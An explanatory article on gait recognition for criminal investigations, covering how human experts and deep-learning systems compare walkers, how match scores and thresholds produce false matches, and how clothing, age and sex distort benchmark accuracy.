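# Gait recognition in criminal investigations: how clothing, age and sex affect who is identified, and whether it is fair

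## What is gait recognition?

Gait recognition is the identification of people from the way they walk, usually from video. Investigators use it when a person's face is masked or too far from the camera to be seen clearly. Either a human expert watches two recordings and compares the walkers by eye, or software reduces each recording to a list of numbers and outputs a score for how alike the two lists are. Both methods are difficult because a person's walk on video changes with their coat, shoes, age and health, and strangers can share any of these.

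### The gait cycle

A gait cycle runs from the moment one heel touches the ground to the moment the same heel touches it again. When the right heel lands, the right foot takes the body's weight, which frees the left foot to lift and swing past. The body moves forward over the right foot until the left foot lands in front, and then the right toes push off. This is the right foot's stance phase, which takes up about 60% of the cycle. During the other 40%, the swing phase, the right foot travels forward through the air. The left foot goes through the same sequence half a cycle later. Because each foot is on the ground for more than half of the cycle, the two stance phases overlap, and both feet are down for roughly a fifth of the cycle.

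*A comprehensive review of gait analysis using deep learning approaches* (Aung and Kusakunniran, 2024) defines the simplest measurements of a walk. Step length is the distance from where one foot lands to where the other lands next. Stride length is the distance between two successive landings of the same foot, so one stride is two steps. Cadence is the number of steps per minute. A person with a step length of 70 cm and a cadence of 110 covers 77 metres a minute and completes a gait cycle (one stride) in about 1.1 seconds. A camera recording 25 frames a second captures about 27 frames of that cycle, while one recording five frames a second captures only five or six and may miss the heel strike.

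A person's walk can help identify them only if it stays much the same from day to day and differs measurably from other people's walks. Van Mastrigt, Celie and colleagues (2018) reviewed the laboratory evidence in *Critical review of the use and scientific basis of forensic gait analysis*. They found that joint angles vary by about 1 to 3 degrees between one person's walks at a steady speed, and by about 2 to 8 degrees between people. Even laboratory motion capture, with markers fixed to the body, is accurate only to about 5 degrees, and surveillance video is probably far less accurate. They concluded that comparing joint angles taken from such video was not meaningful with the techniques of the time.

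### Why investigators want it

A mask and gloves hide a robber's face and fingerprints, but the robber still has to walk in and out of the bank. A camera can record that walk without the robber's cooperation, and from so far away that the face is only a few pixels. Castro-Méndez, Tovaruela-Carrión and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic podiatry in the identification of gait by CCTV*, add that people usually do not know they are being recorded, so they have no particular reason to disguise their walk. Aung and Kusakunniran also consider a walk harder to disguise than a face.

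Gait has not been shown to be unique to each person, although some of the literature says it is, and Aung and Kusakunniran say so several times. A 2017 primer on gait evidence for courts, published by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reports no known evidence that gait is unique at the level of detail that forensic measurement can reach, now or in the foreseeable future. Scoffield (2022) quotes the primer's summary in full in *The Queen v Raymond O'Neill*, a ruling of the Crown Court in Belfast. Castro-Méndez and colleagues likewise rank gait below fingerprints and DNA, because nobody can tell a court that no other person walks in a similar way.

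A walk can still be useful without being unique, much as a blood group can, provided someone knows how common its features are. (Likelihood ratios, a measure of the strength of evidence, depend on exactly that knowledge.)

### Two practices under one name

Observer-based gait analysis, which practitioners usually call forensic gait analysis, grew out of clinical work with patients. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice for Forensic Gait Analysis* (2020), which applies in England and Wales, uses the term for examining how people walk, comparing their gaits and evaluating the result for a criminal investigation. The expert works through a checklist of features, such as whether a foot turns outward, whether the trunk sways and how the arms swing. One British checklist, the Sheffield Features of Gait Tool, has 113 entries.

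An expert witness in the O'Neill case explained her method. She first graded the features she saw in the footage of the unknown person, for instance as "marked", "slight" or present only on some steps. She made separate entries for the footage of the known person and then compared the two sets. She generally wanted footage with six full steps, three on each side. She did not give any feature extra weight or calculate a number. Her conclusion was an opinion, which she placed on a scale of verbal expressions of support. The Regulator's code also suggests viewing the footage of the unknown person first, as one safeguard against bias.

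Automated gait recognition comes from computer vision. The software isolates the walker in each frame, either as a silhouette (the person's outline, without colour or texture) or as a skeleton of estimated joint positions. From the whole sequence, it computes a gait signature, a list of numbers for comparing this walker with others. Most recent systems use deep learning, in which a network of simple computing units adjusts itself to many example recordings until its signatures distinguish the people in them, so no programmer has to specify which body parts to measure. Aung and Kusakunniran point out that these algorithms may or may not use anatomical principles, whereas human experts borrow ideas from clinical gait analysis.

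The two practices also differ in what counts as gait. The Regulator's code excludes clothing analysis, height estimation and body mapping from forensic gait analysis, so an expert who follows it has to leave the suspect's coat out of the analysis. A silhouette includes the coat and the walker's build, and software trained on silhouettes can use anything in the outline that helps to tell apart the people in its training data, whether or not it relates to movement.

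For this reason, evidence about visual comparison by experts is of little use in judging automated methods, and vice versa. The Royal Society's primer covers only visual comparison, and it states that automated methods would need separate rigorous testing before courts could rely on them. Writers on the subject sometimes mix the two. Aung and Kusakunniran's review is about deep learning, but two of the criminal cases it recounts, a Danish bank robbery and a British burglary, depended on human experts who watched the video.

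### Verification and identification

Investigators can use gait software in two ways, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), a glossary from two international standards bodies, has terms for both. Verification means checking a claim about one person, such as whether the person in a recording is the suspect. Identification means searching a database to find out who the recorded person is. The recording of the unknown person is called the probe, and the recordings of known people make up the gallery.

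Suppose a camera films an unknown man outside a shop at night, and the police hold recordings of five people. The software compares the footage from the shop, called the probe, with each of the five recordings. For each comparison, it outputs a match score from 0 to 1 that measures how alike the two gait signatures are. (Some systems output a distance instead, where a lower number means more alike.) Someone also has to choose a threshold, in this example 0.80, above which the system declares a match.

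| Person in the gallery | Match score with the probe | Decision at a threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.41 | No match |
| Ben | 0.78 | No match |
| Carla | 0.66 | No match |
| David | 0.83 | Match |
| Elif | 0.35 | No match |

Now suppose the man outside the shop was Ben. If the police suspect David and check only him, the system reports a match. This is a false match, because the recordings show two different men. If they check only Ben, the system reports no match. This is a false non-match, because both recordings show the same man. Lowering the threshold makes false non-matches less likely but false matches more likely, and raising it does the reverse. At 0.75 the system would match Ben correctly, but it would also match David. At 0.85 it would correctly reject David but still fail to match Ben. No threshold gives the right result for both men, because David's score is higher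 than Ben's.

In identification, the software ranks everyone in the gallery by similarity to the probe. It ranks David first and Ben second, so the top match is the wrong man. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of probes for which the top match is the right person. If the police ran five probes, one for each person in the gallery, and only Ben's was matched to the wrong person, rank-1 accuracy would be 80%.

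Researchers often report rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the right person comes top of the list. This figure is easy to over-interpret because it applies only when the right person is in the gallery, the set of people already recorded. If the police search for a man they have never recorded, someone else will still come top. ISO/IEC do not count a list of likely candidates as an identification decision.

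A threshold helps here because it lets the system return nobody, but it offers less protection as the gallery grows. Suppose the system wrongly matches 1% of all pairs of strangers and the comparisons are independent. Someone who is not in a gallery of N people then has a 1 − 0.99^N chance of being matched to at least one of them, which is about 5% for five people and above 99.9% for 1,000.

How strongly David's score of 0.83 suggests that he was outside the shop depends on how often two recordings of the same person score that high, and how often recordings of two different people do. The score does not mean there is an 83% chance that he was there, even if it meets the threshold. ISO/IEC note that when a system confirms a claim, this "does not determine truth" and indicates only that the comparison met the threshold.

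### Covariates and confounders

A coat could explain why David scores higher than Ben, the man in the probe recording. Suppose Ben wore a long coat in the probe but a T-shirt when the police recorded him for the gallery. The coat covers his thighs and alters his outline, so his two recordings look less alike and his match score falls below the threshold. The coat is then a covariate, a condition that changes the recording though the person is the same. Suppose also that David wore a long coat in his gallery recording. His outline now resembles Ben's in the probe because of the coat, and his score rises above the threshold. For David the coat is a confounder, because it changes the match score and an investigator can mistake its effect for evidence of identity.

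As a covariate, age can do the same over a longer period. People tend to walk more slowly and take shorter steps as they grow old, so a recording from many years ago may be a poor guide to how the same person walks today. Two elderly men may also share a slow, short step, and if one of them is the only elderly man in the gallery, he may rank first for that reason alone.

Sex fits the first role less neatly, because it rarely changes between two recordings of one person. It acts as a covariate mostly through things that go with it and do change, such as heeled shoes, skirts or pregnancy. As a confounder it is more straightforward. Men on average walk faster and with longer strides than women, and body shape differs too. Software that could tell only men from women would narrow the five people in the gallery to Ben and David, and a blind guess would then be right half of the time instead of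 one time in five. It would have learned nothing about which of the two men was outside the shop. (ISO/IEC distinguish sex, a classification by bodily characteristics or genotype, from gender, which rests on social, cultural or behavioural factors and usually on what people declare. The gender label in a gait dataset may record either one, or an annotator's guess.)

Aung and Kusakunniran's review, which draws on 79 articles, lists clothing and age both as clues to identity and as sources of error, without connecting the two roles. One passage lists "soft biometrics", traits that can help to infer who someone is or what group they belong to: body shape, gender, age, emotion, clothing and shoes. The next lists factors that make gait analysis less accurate: clothing, the environment, medical conditions, pain, fatigue and age. The review also, in effect, treats a limp both as a way to narrow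 down suspects and as an obstacle to measurement.

Van Mastrigt and colleagues include gender, age and clothing in their table of things that influence gait. Clothing appears twice because it can change both how a person walks and what the camera or analyst can see. A heavy coat may do both, and nobody can separate the two effects using only the match score.

A factor can be on both lists because a trait that many people share can rule out those who lack it but can't help tell apart those who have it. This matters more in a criminal case than in a random gallery, because police tend to pick suspects who already fit a description. If a witness saw a young man in a dark hooded jacket, the suspects will mostly be young men, and some will own such a jacket. Each of them, including those who were nowhere near the scene, may score higher against the probe than a random passer-by would.

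## How does a deep network turn a walk into a match score?

A deep network first reduces each recording of a walk to a gait signature, a list of a few thousand numbers. A short formula then calculates the distance between two signatures, and a small distance gives a high match score. Training on thousands of recordings determines what the numbers measure, and the numbers may describe a person's build as well as how they move. Sepas-Moghaddam and Etemad (2021), in *Deep Gait Recognition*, date the rise of deep learning in this field to 2015.

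### From video to silhouettes

First, detection software draws a box around each pedestrian in every frame, and tracking software links each person's boxes across frames into a sequence. If two people cross paths and the tracker swaps them, the sequence contains parts of both their walks, but the later steps treat it as one person's.

The software then labels each pixel in the box as person or background, which gives a white silhouette on black. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to do this. Older systems used background subtraction, which compares each frame with the empty scene and keeps whatever has changed. Newer ones use a separate deep network that finds the outlines of people. Developers remove colour and texture because a network trained on colour video might learn to recognise a red jacket instead of a walk. This also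 removes some information about the body. For example, an arm that passes in front of the trunk disappears, since both are white.

Next, the software rescales every silhouette to the same size, so someone far from the camera fills the picture as fully as someone close to it. *GaitSet* (Chao, He and colleagues, 2018) used pictures 64 pixels high and 44 wide, and many later systems do the same. Rescaling also removes a person's real height, because a man of 1.90 metres and a man of 1.60 metres both fill the 64 rows. It keeps their proportions, including shoulder width and leg length relative to the whole body.

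A poor silhouette makes every later step less reliable, and silhouettes are often poor in the dark. *MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares systems on SUSTech1K, an outdoor dataset of 1,050 people. DeepGaitV2, a leading silhouette system, ranks the right person first (its rank-1 accuracy) in 87.4% of searches in normal conditions and 28.8% at night. Duan and colleagues raised the night figure to 57.2% by adding joint angles estimated from the video, but more than four in ten night-time searches still ranked the wrong person first.

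### From silhouettes to a gait signature

Fan, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenGait*, built a deliberately simple system called GaitBase, and most silhouette systems follow a similar plan.

A convolutional network first processes each silhouette separately. It slides small filters, here 3 by 3 pixels, across the picture, and each filter outputs a high number wherever the pixels match a particular pattern, such as a slanting edge. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger patterns, perhaps a bent knee. In GaitBase, the result for each frame is a coarse grid of 16 rows and 11 columns, with 512 numbers in each cell.

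Temporal pooling then merges the frames. For each position in the grid, the software keeps the largest value across all frames. Suppose one filter responds to a wide gap between the feet, and its values in four frames are 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4. The pooled value is 0.9, regardless of the frames' order.

After pooling, the software cuts the grid into horizontal strips, so that the head, trunk and legs are separated, and condenses each strip into a short list of numbers. Together, these lists form the gait signature. In the version of DeepGaitV2 that Duan and colleagues use, the signature has 256 numbers for each of 16 strips, or 4,096 in total. Chao and colleagues' GaitSet divides the body at five scales, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 strips, to capture both the whole outline and its details.

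To compare two recordings, the software computes the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their lists of numbers for each strip, then averages the distances over all strips. Systems that output a match score convert this average distance *d* into a score, for example with the formula 1/(1 + *d*). A distance of 0.20 would give 0.83, David's score in the earlier example, and a distance of 0.28 would give 0.78, Ben's score.

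The network has to process each recording only once, so large searches are fast. Chao and colleagues ran a test with 133,780 sequences in seven minutes on eight graphics processors.

### How training sets the distances

The distances are meaningless until the network is trained. Training adjusts the network's internal settings until recordings of the same person are close together and recordings of different people are further apart. It usually uses the triplet loss, a penalty computed from three recordings: an anchor, another recording of the same person, and a recording of someone else.

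loss = max(0, *m* + *d*(anchor, same person) − *d*(anchor, other person))

Here *d* is the distance between two signatures and *m* is a margin, which both Chao and colleagues and Fan and colleagues set to 0.2. The loss is zero only if the other person's signature is at least *m* further from the anchor than the same person's signature is.

Suppose the anchor is a recording of Ben in a T-shirt. A recording of Ben in a long coat is at a distance of 0.50 from it, and a recording of David is at 0.40. The loss is max(0, 0.2 + 0.50 − 0.40) = 0.30. The training software calculates how each setting in the network contributed to this loss and changes each one slightly to reduce it. After many such steps, the distance might be 0.45 to Ben's other recording and 0.55 to David's. The order is now correct, but the gap is smaller than the margin, so the loss is still 0.10. Once the distances reach 0.35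 and 0.60, the sum inside the formula is −0.05, so the loss is zero and this triplet has no further effect.

Chao and colleagues trained GaitSet on CASIA-B, a laboratory dataset, in batches of eight people with 16 recordings each. Each batch contains 215,040 possible triplets. Fan and colleagues add a second penalty, the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives a low probability to the correct person among those in the training data.

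The people in the test recordings are not on that list, so the network has to measure people it was not trained on. It can use any property that stays stable in one person and varies between people in the training data. The triplet loss has no term specific to walking, and both arm swing and hip width can reduce it. If nobody in the training data ever changed clothes, the network could also use a coat to tell people apart.

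### The main benchmarks

Researchers compare systems on shared datasets called benchmarks. The sizes and settings below come from Fan and colleagues and from *Gait Recognition in the Wild* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), which presents the GREW dataset.

| Dataset | People | Sequences | Cameras or views | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B (2006) | 124 | 13,640 | 11 | Laboratory; people follow a set course normally, with a bag and in a coat |
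| OU-MVLP (2018) | 10,307 | 288,596 | 14 | Controlled; people follow a set course in one walking condition |
| GREW (2021) | 26,345 | 128,671 | 882 | Large public area; nearly 3,500 hours of video |
| Gait3D (2022) | 4,000 | 25,309 | 39 | Supermarket; 1,090 hours of video |

The people in each dataset are split into a training group and a test group. A random guess would be right 2% of the time in the usual CASIA-B test, which involves only 50 people, and about 0.02% of the time in the GREW test, which involves 6,000. A high score on CASIA-B is therefore a poor guide to how a system would perform when searching a city's cameras.

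Fan and colleagues found that most existing systems lost more than 40 percentage points of accuracy when they moved from indoor to outdoor datasets. GaitGL, a system from 2021, scored 97.4% on normal walking in CASIA-B and 29.7% on Gait3D. Silhouettes are worse outdoors because objects and other people block the view, lighting changes, and backgrounds are cluttered.

Indoor scores have been close to 100% for years. On normal walking in CASIA-B, Chao and colleagues reached 95.0% in 2018, and *GaitGS* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reached 98.2%. Duan and colleagues report that Origins, the system in *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026), scored 99.3% on a version of CASIA-B with better silhouettes. On OU-MVLP, Shen and colleagues reported a best score of 98.3% as of 2023. OU-MVLP scores also depend on whether researchers count searches that no system can get right because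 the person has no matching recording in the gallery. Excluding those searches raised GaitSet's score from 87.1% to 93.3%.

### The main kinds of model and what they discard

**Gait energy images.** Before deep learning, many systems used the gait energy image, which is the average of all the silhouettes in a gait cycle. In this grey image, the trunk is bright because it is in the same place in every frame, while the moving legs are a faint blur. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Skeleton-based Gait Recognition* (2022) notes that the image is easy to process but loses most of the information about timing. Chao and colleagues trained the same network on energy images and on separate silhouettes. Accuracy on normal walking in CASIA-B was 80.4% with energy images and 91.3% with silhouettes. They attributed part of the gain to having more training data, since one recording yields one energy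 image but dozens of silhouettes.

**GaitSet** keeps the separate silhouettes but treats them as an unordered set. Chao and colleagues argue that the order is unnecessary because each silhouette's shape shows which point in the gait cycle it comes from. This helps when footage has gaps. With only seven frames picked at random from each recording, GaitSet found the right person in 82.5% of searches. It can also combine footage from different cameras. Accuracy was 87.7% with ten frames from one angle and rose to 93.7% with five frames from each of two angles 90 degrees apart.

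**GaitPart** (2020) and **GaitGL** (2021) use the order of the frames. GaitPart processes horizontal regions of the body separately and follows small movements between neighbouring frames. GaitGL uses filters that extend across several frames as well as across the picture, some for the whole body and some for parts of it. Both were more accurate than GaitSet in the laboratory but less accurate on Gait3D. When Fan and colleagues replaced GaitPart's regional filters with ordinary ones, its accuracy on Gait3D rose from 29.2% to 36.2%. They suspect that dividing the body into regions works badly when the silhouettes are poor, and that missing frames and changes in walking speed harm systems that depend on frame order.

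GaitBase again treats the frames as unordered, but uses a deeper network. Its developers also randomly flipped, rotated and partly erased the training silhouettes to prepare it for messy footage. DeepGaitV2 is deeper still, and some of its filters span three consecutive frames, so it can respond to movement.

In a skeleton method, pose-estimation software marks points on the body, typically 17, including the knees and elbows. The system uses only the positions of these points and discards the outline, which should make it less sensitive to clothing. Guo and colleagues say such methods usually score lower than silhouette methods because the software often misplaces joints in low-quality images and because a skeleton lacks information about body shape, which helps to identify people.

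**Large vision models.** BigGait (2024) extracts features from colour video using a large vision model, a network that other developers have already trained on images for general purposes. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes BigGait's three branches. One removes the background, another transforms the features, and a third suppresses fine texture so that the result resembles a skeleton. Successors include BiggerGait and DenoisingGait (both 2025) and GaitMax (2026). Colour video gives these systems more information than a silhouette would, but that includes the colour and pattern of clothes, which the systems have to suppress.

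Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DPAGait*, published a comparison in November 2026 that includes the following rank-1 accuracies on the two outdoor benchmarks.

| System | Input | GREW | Gait3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaitSet (2019) | Silhouettes, unordered | 46.3% | 36.7% |
| GaitPart (2020) | Silhouettes, ordered | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| GaitGL (2021) | Silhouettes, ordered | 47.3% | 29.7% |
| GaitBase (2023) | Silhouettes, unordered | 60.1% | 64.6% |
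| DeepGaitV2 (2025) | Silhouettes, ordered | 77.7% | 74.4% |
| SkeletonGait (2024) | Skeletons | 77.4% | 38.1% |
| SkeletonGait++ (2024) | Silhouettes and skeletons | 85.8% | 77.6% |

SkeletonGait is nearly as accurate as DeepGaitV2 on GREW but only about half as accurate on Gait3D, so a ranking from one dataset may not hold on another.

SkeletonGait++ has the highest GREW score in the comparison, 85.8%. The highest Gait3D score is 85.6%, from a version of the MultiGait++ system that Lin and colleagues modified to use silhouettes with skeletons drawn on them, along with labelled body parts. Recent systems that use silhouettes alone score somewhat lower. *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 81.2% on GREW and 78.3% on Gait3D, and *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 81.0% and 76.7%.

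In these tests, the training and test recordings show different people but come from the same dataset. Accuracy drops sharply when the recordings come from different datasets. Lin and colleagues' system, DPAGait, scored 81.6% on Gait3D after training on other Gait3D recordings, but only 26.3% after training on SUSTech1K. Systems built on large vision models seem to be more accurate on footage from a new dataset. Duan and colleagues compared systems trained on CCPG, a dataset of 200 people, and tested on SUSTech1K. DeepGaitV2 scored 38.4%, BigGait 56.4% and Gait-X, which combines silhouettes with colour video, 73.4%. Footage from a police force's cameras is unlikely to be in any training set, so these results are probably a better guide to accuracy in an investigation than the record benchmark scores.

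### Does the network measure movement or body shape?

GaitSet cannot use the order of the frames, so it gives a video the same signature even if the frames are shuffled or played backwards. It would also give almost the same signature to two people who pass through the same poses at different speeds, although most people would consider speed part of how someone walks. GaitSet still reached 95.0% accuracy on normal walking in CASIA-B, so a system can be very accurate in the laboratory without any information about sequence.

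GaitSet can still pick up movement as well as build, because a pile of silhouettes shows how far the legs open and how far the arms swing. Chao and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of frames and levelled off at about 25, roughly one gait cycle, and they concluded that GaitSet makes full use of timing information. That conclusion seems too strong. Extra frames also give the system more chances of a clean silhouette, so accuracy could rise the same way in a system that measured only build.

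*Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Representation Learning for Gait Recognition* (2023) argues that treating frames as unordered can miss local movements that help to tell people apart. DeepGaitV2 uses the order of frames and beats GaitBase by 17.6 points on GREW and 9.8 points on Gait3D. But it is also a deeper network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using frame order.

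Tests that change only the information about movement find smaller effects. Lin and colleagues drew skeletons onto the silhouettes, first as still poses and then with a record of how the pose changed over three frames. The record of change added 0.3 points on SUSTech1K and 1.9 points on Gait3D. (The underlying network was DeepGaitV2, which can already respond to movement, so the test shows only what extra information about movement contributes.)

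Duan and colleagues built a system, MHRGait, that does not use the outline. It describes each frame with 184 numbers for the posture of the body and hands, and leaves out the numbers for body shape. It scored 67.8% on SUSTech1K, slightly above GaitSet's 65.0% but well below DeepGaitV2's 82.3%. Without the component that tracks posture over time, it still scored 65.6%. Posture can therefore identify many people without an outline, and most of that accuracy does not depend on how one posture follows another. The posture numbers may still contain some information about build, because software estimates them from pictures of the body.

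Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*, tested shape and movement separately. They used motion-capture recordings of 57 people, each with 62 reflective markers on the body and 20 recorded strides, and trained a simple classifier to name the walker. The classifier named the right person 94% of the time from only the first pose in each stride, and 91% of the time from each stride's average pose. A random guess would be right less than 2% of the time. When the researchers instead removed body proportions and kept the movement, accuracy did not fall. In clean data on a small group, either shape or movement is nearly enough by itself to identify someone. Matching strangers on surveillance video is much harder, because this classifier had trained on other strides by the same 57 people.

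This overlap makes it hard to find out what a trained network uses. If shape and movement both identify a person, removing one may barely change the accuracy, even if the network normally relies on it. Hanisch and colleagues raise the related problem that methods for explaining a finished model's decisions can miss a useful feature because the model used another feature with the same information instead.

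Researchers also map the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. *On Denoising Walking Videos for Gait Recognition* (2025), which presents DenoisingGait, includes maps in which one set of features avoids heavily textured areas and another mainly follows moving body parts. *Language-Guided and Motion-Aware Gait Representation for Generalizable Recognition* (2026) uses written descriptions to direct a network towards the arms and legs. But a map shows only where the important pixels are, so a highlighted thigh could mean that the network is responding to how the leg swings or to how thick it is.

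*Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) blurs the edges of silhouettes while keeping the motion, and recognition remains strong. The paper concludes that its models depend more on how a person carries out an action than on a fixed body shape. However, blurring removes only fine detail, and a broad person still looks broad, so the models may still be using body shape. The original videos also show people in jerseys performing actions, so the result may not apply to ordinary walking.

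Many developers treat body shape as useful information and try to capture more of it. *Gait Recognition Using 3-D Human Body Shape Inference* (2022) adds a separate description of body shape to four existing systems, including GaitSet, GaitPart and GaitGL, to improve them. This makes sense if the only goal is to find the right person, but it means a high match score from a silhouette system is not necessarily evidence that two people walk alike. The score mixes build, posture and movement, and an investigator cannot tell how much each contributed. If the police picked a suspect partly for his build, treating a high score as further evidence may count his build twice.

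## How much does clothing change the result?

A change of clothes can make a gait recognition system unreliable. In the standard laboratory test, a coat makes the system rank the wrong person first about six times as often. When researchers filmed the same people on different days, the best video system's accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 59% and 73%. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* calls clothing change one of the biggest bottlenecks in the field. Wearing the same outfit in both recordings can also raise accuracy, so tests filmed on a single day can overstate the accuracy an investigator should expect.

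### How clothes change a match score

Clothing can change a person's outline without changing how they walk. A long coat widens the trunk, covers the thighs and hides much of the gap between the legs, and all of these changes appear in the silhouette.

Clothes and loads can also change how a person walks. A tight skirt shortens the step, a high heel tilts the foot, and a heavy bag makes the carrier lean. Shen and colleagues note that heavy loads can significantly alter how people move, and that researchers have paid less attention to this than to changes in appearance. Better silhouettes can't solve this, because the limbs move differently.

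In the earlier example of Ben and David, a coat can cause both kinds of error. The probe shows Ben in a long coat. In the gallery, Ben wears a T-shirt and David wears a long coat like the one in the probe. The system compares the body in four strips and turns the average distance into a match score, using the same formula and 0.80 threshold as before. The last two columns show what the distances would be if both men had worn T-shirts in every recording.

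| | Ben (coat) and Ben (T-shirt) | Ben (coat) and David (coat) | Ben and Ben, no coats | Ben and David, no coats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Trunk | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Thighs | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Lower legs | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Average distance | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Match score | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Decision | No match (wrong) | Match (wrong) | Match (right) | No match (right) |

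The system is right about both men without coats, but when they wear coats it misses Ben and matches David. The head and lower legs still point to Ben, but the two strips under the coat outweigh them.

### Coats and bags in the laboratory

CASIA-B, the laboratory dataset from 2006, was an early attempt to measure how a coat affects gait recognition. Each of its 124 people walked six times normally, twice with a bag and twice in a coat. In the usual test, described in *Learning Effective Gait Features For Gait Recognition Using Deep Convolutional Autoencoder*, researchers train the system on 74 people and test it on the other 50. Four normal walks per person form the gallery, and the other two normal walks, the two bag walks and the two coat walks are the probes.

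These are the rank-1 accuracies that *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* gives for four silhouette systems.

| System | Normal | Bag | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaitSet (2019) | 95.0% | 87.2% | 70.4% |
| GaitPart (2020) | 96.2% | 91.5% | 78.7% |
| GLN (2020) | 96.9% | 94.0% | 77.5% |
| GaitGL (2021) | 97.4% | 94.5% | 83.6% |

GaitGL ranks the wrong person first in 2.6% of normal searches and 16.4% of searches where the person wears a coat. Carrying a bag raises the error rate much less, probably because a bag covers less of the body.

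Bags and coats reduce accuracy much less in recent systems than in older methods. With the camera at the side, the gait energy image, an older method that averages silhouettes, scored 97.6% on normal walks, 52.0% with a bag and 32.7% with a coat. Origins, the recent system in *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition*, averages 95.7% over the three conditions.

The people in CASIA-B walked in all three conditions in a single session, so ageing, injury or a new haircut cannot explain the drop. This is good evidence that the coat is responsible. But the test covers only one of the two errors in the example. Nobody in the gallery wears a coat, so a stranger in a coat like the one in the probe can never be the top match. A system could therefore score 100% on this test and still make the other error, matching David.

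### Changing the whole outfit

Adding a coat over the same trousers and shoes is a mild change compared with how much people's clothes vary from week to week. Li, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Exploration of Person Re-identification and Gait Recognition*, presented a dataset called CCPG to test larger changes. They filmed 200 volunteers with ten cameras in and around an idle factory building. Each volunteer walked the same route first in their own clothes and then in other combinations, wearing seven outfits in all. The new items came from a shared pool of 13 tops, eight pairs of trousers or shorts, and five bags.

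The table gives rank-1 accuracy when people changed everything except their shoes, only the top, only the trousers, or only whether they carried a bag. The figures for SkeletonGait and GaitSet come from *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026), and the others come from *Identity World Model* (Ye, Narayan and Patel, November 2026).

| System | Input | Whole outfit | Top | Trousers | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
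| SkeletonGait | Skeletons | 40.4% | 48.5% | 53.0% | 61.7% |
| GaitSet | Silhouettes | 60.2% | 65.2% | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| GaitBase | Silhouettes | 71.6% | 75.0% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| DeepGaitV2 | Silhouettes | 78.6% | 84.8% | 80.7% | 89.2% |
| FoundationGait | Silhouettes | 84.0% | 87.5% | 85.5% | 91.7% |
| AP3D | Colour video | 53.4% | 57.3% | 69.7% | 91.4% |
| BiggerGait | Colour video | 89.8% | 92.1% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
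| IDWorld | Colour video | 92.3% | 94.9% | 94.0% | 97.9% |

AP3D is a person re-identification system, which matches people by their general appearance instead of their walk. It beats DeepGaitV2 when only the bag changes but trails it by 25 points when the whole outfit changes. BiggerGait and IDWorld also use colour video but are designed to depend less on clothes. IDWorld, built by Ye and colleagues, loses fewer than six points between the easiest and hardest columns.

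CCGR, another dataset, tests clothing along with many other conditions. Zou, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Covariate Gait Recognition*, filmed 970 people aged 6 to 70 with 33 cameras in a warehouse. Each person walked in 53 conditions, which took about two hours. Participants chose thick coats from a stock of 20, carried boxes and bags (some with 8 to 15 kg of extra weight), climbed stairs, and often combined several of these. The best silhouette system, DeepGaitV2, scored 42.5%. We can't tell from this figure how much clothing alone matters, because the tests also included ramps, crowds and cameras directly overhead.

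Zou and colleagues also ran an easier test in which the gallery contained only normal walks, as in CASIA-B, and DeepGaitV2 scored 55.2%. In the harder test, the gallery can show people in any condition, so it may include a stranger in a thick coat when the person in the probe is wearing one too. Some of the errors behind the lower score are therefore probably like the match with David, although nobody has counted them separately.

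Colour video seems to solve most of the problem on CCGR-MINI, a smaller version of CCGR. According to Ye and colleagues, FoundationGait reaches 53.3% with silhouettes, while BigGait reaches 88.0% and IDWorld 89.2% with colour video. But people in CCGR put a coat over the clothes they were already wearing, so a colour system could learn to recognise their trousers or shoes.

Another test by Ye and colleagues suggests that this happens. They trained systems on CCGR-MINI and tested them on CCPG without further training. When only the bag changed, BiggerGait scored 86.7% and DeepGaitV2 69.9%. When the whole outfit changed, their scores were nearly equal, at 23.2% for BiggerGait and 23.0% for DeepGaitV2.

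### When the same outfit helps

In GREW, the large outdoor dataset, people who carry something are easier to recognise. Guo and colleagues labelled what people carried and wore, then measured the rank-1 accuracy of their own silhouette system, SPOSGait, for each group of probes.

| Person in the probe | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Carries nothing | 62.26% |
| Carries a shoulder bag | 73.35% |
| Carries a backpack | 74.46% |
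| Lifts or carries another object | 75.08% |
| Carries a handbag | 79.45% |
| Wears long clothes, top and bottom | 73.79% |
| Wears short clothes, top and bottom | 76.92% |
| Wears a skirt | 77.48% |
| All probes | 74.80% |

People carrying any kind of bag or load score 11 to 17 points higher here than people carrying nothing, whereas in CASIA-B a bag lowers accuracy. This is probably because Guo and colleagues took all their footage on one day in July 2020. Someone who passes one camera with a handbag probably still has it at the next, and it makes the same bulge in both silhouettes. In CASIA-B the bag appears in the probe but never in the gallery, so it makes the two recordings less alike.

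*BarbieGait* (2026), which presents a dataset of computer-generated people, supports part of this explanation by describing clothing variation in GREW as limited. But some people changed clothes on the day of filming, and Guo and colleagues show an example.

Sex is another possible explanation, since most people with handbags or skirts are probably women, and SPOSGait recognised women more accurately in most age groups. This could account for the whole advantage of skirts, which is under three points. It is a weaker explanation for backpacks and other loads, which also had a gain of about 12 points.

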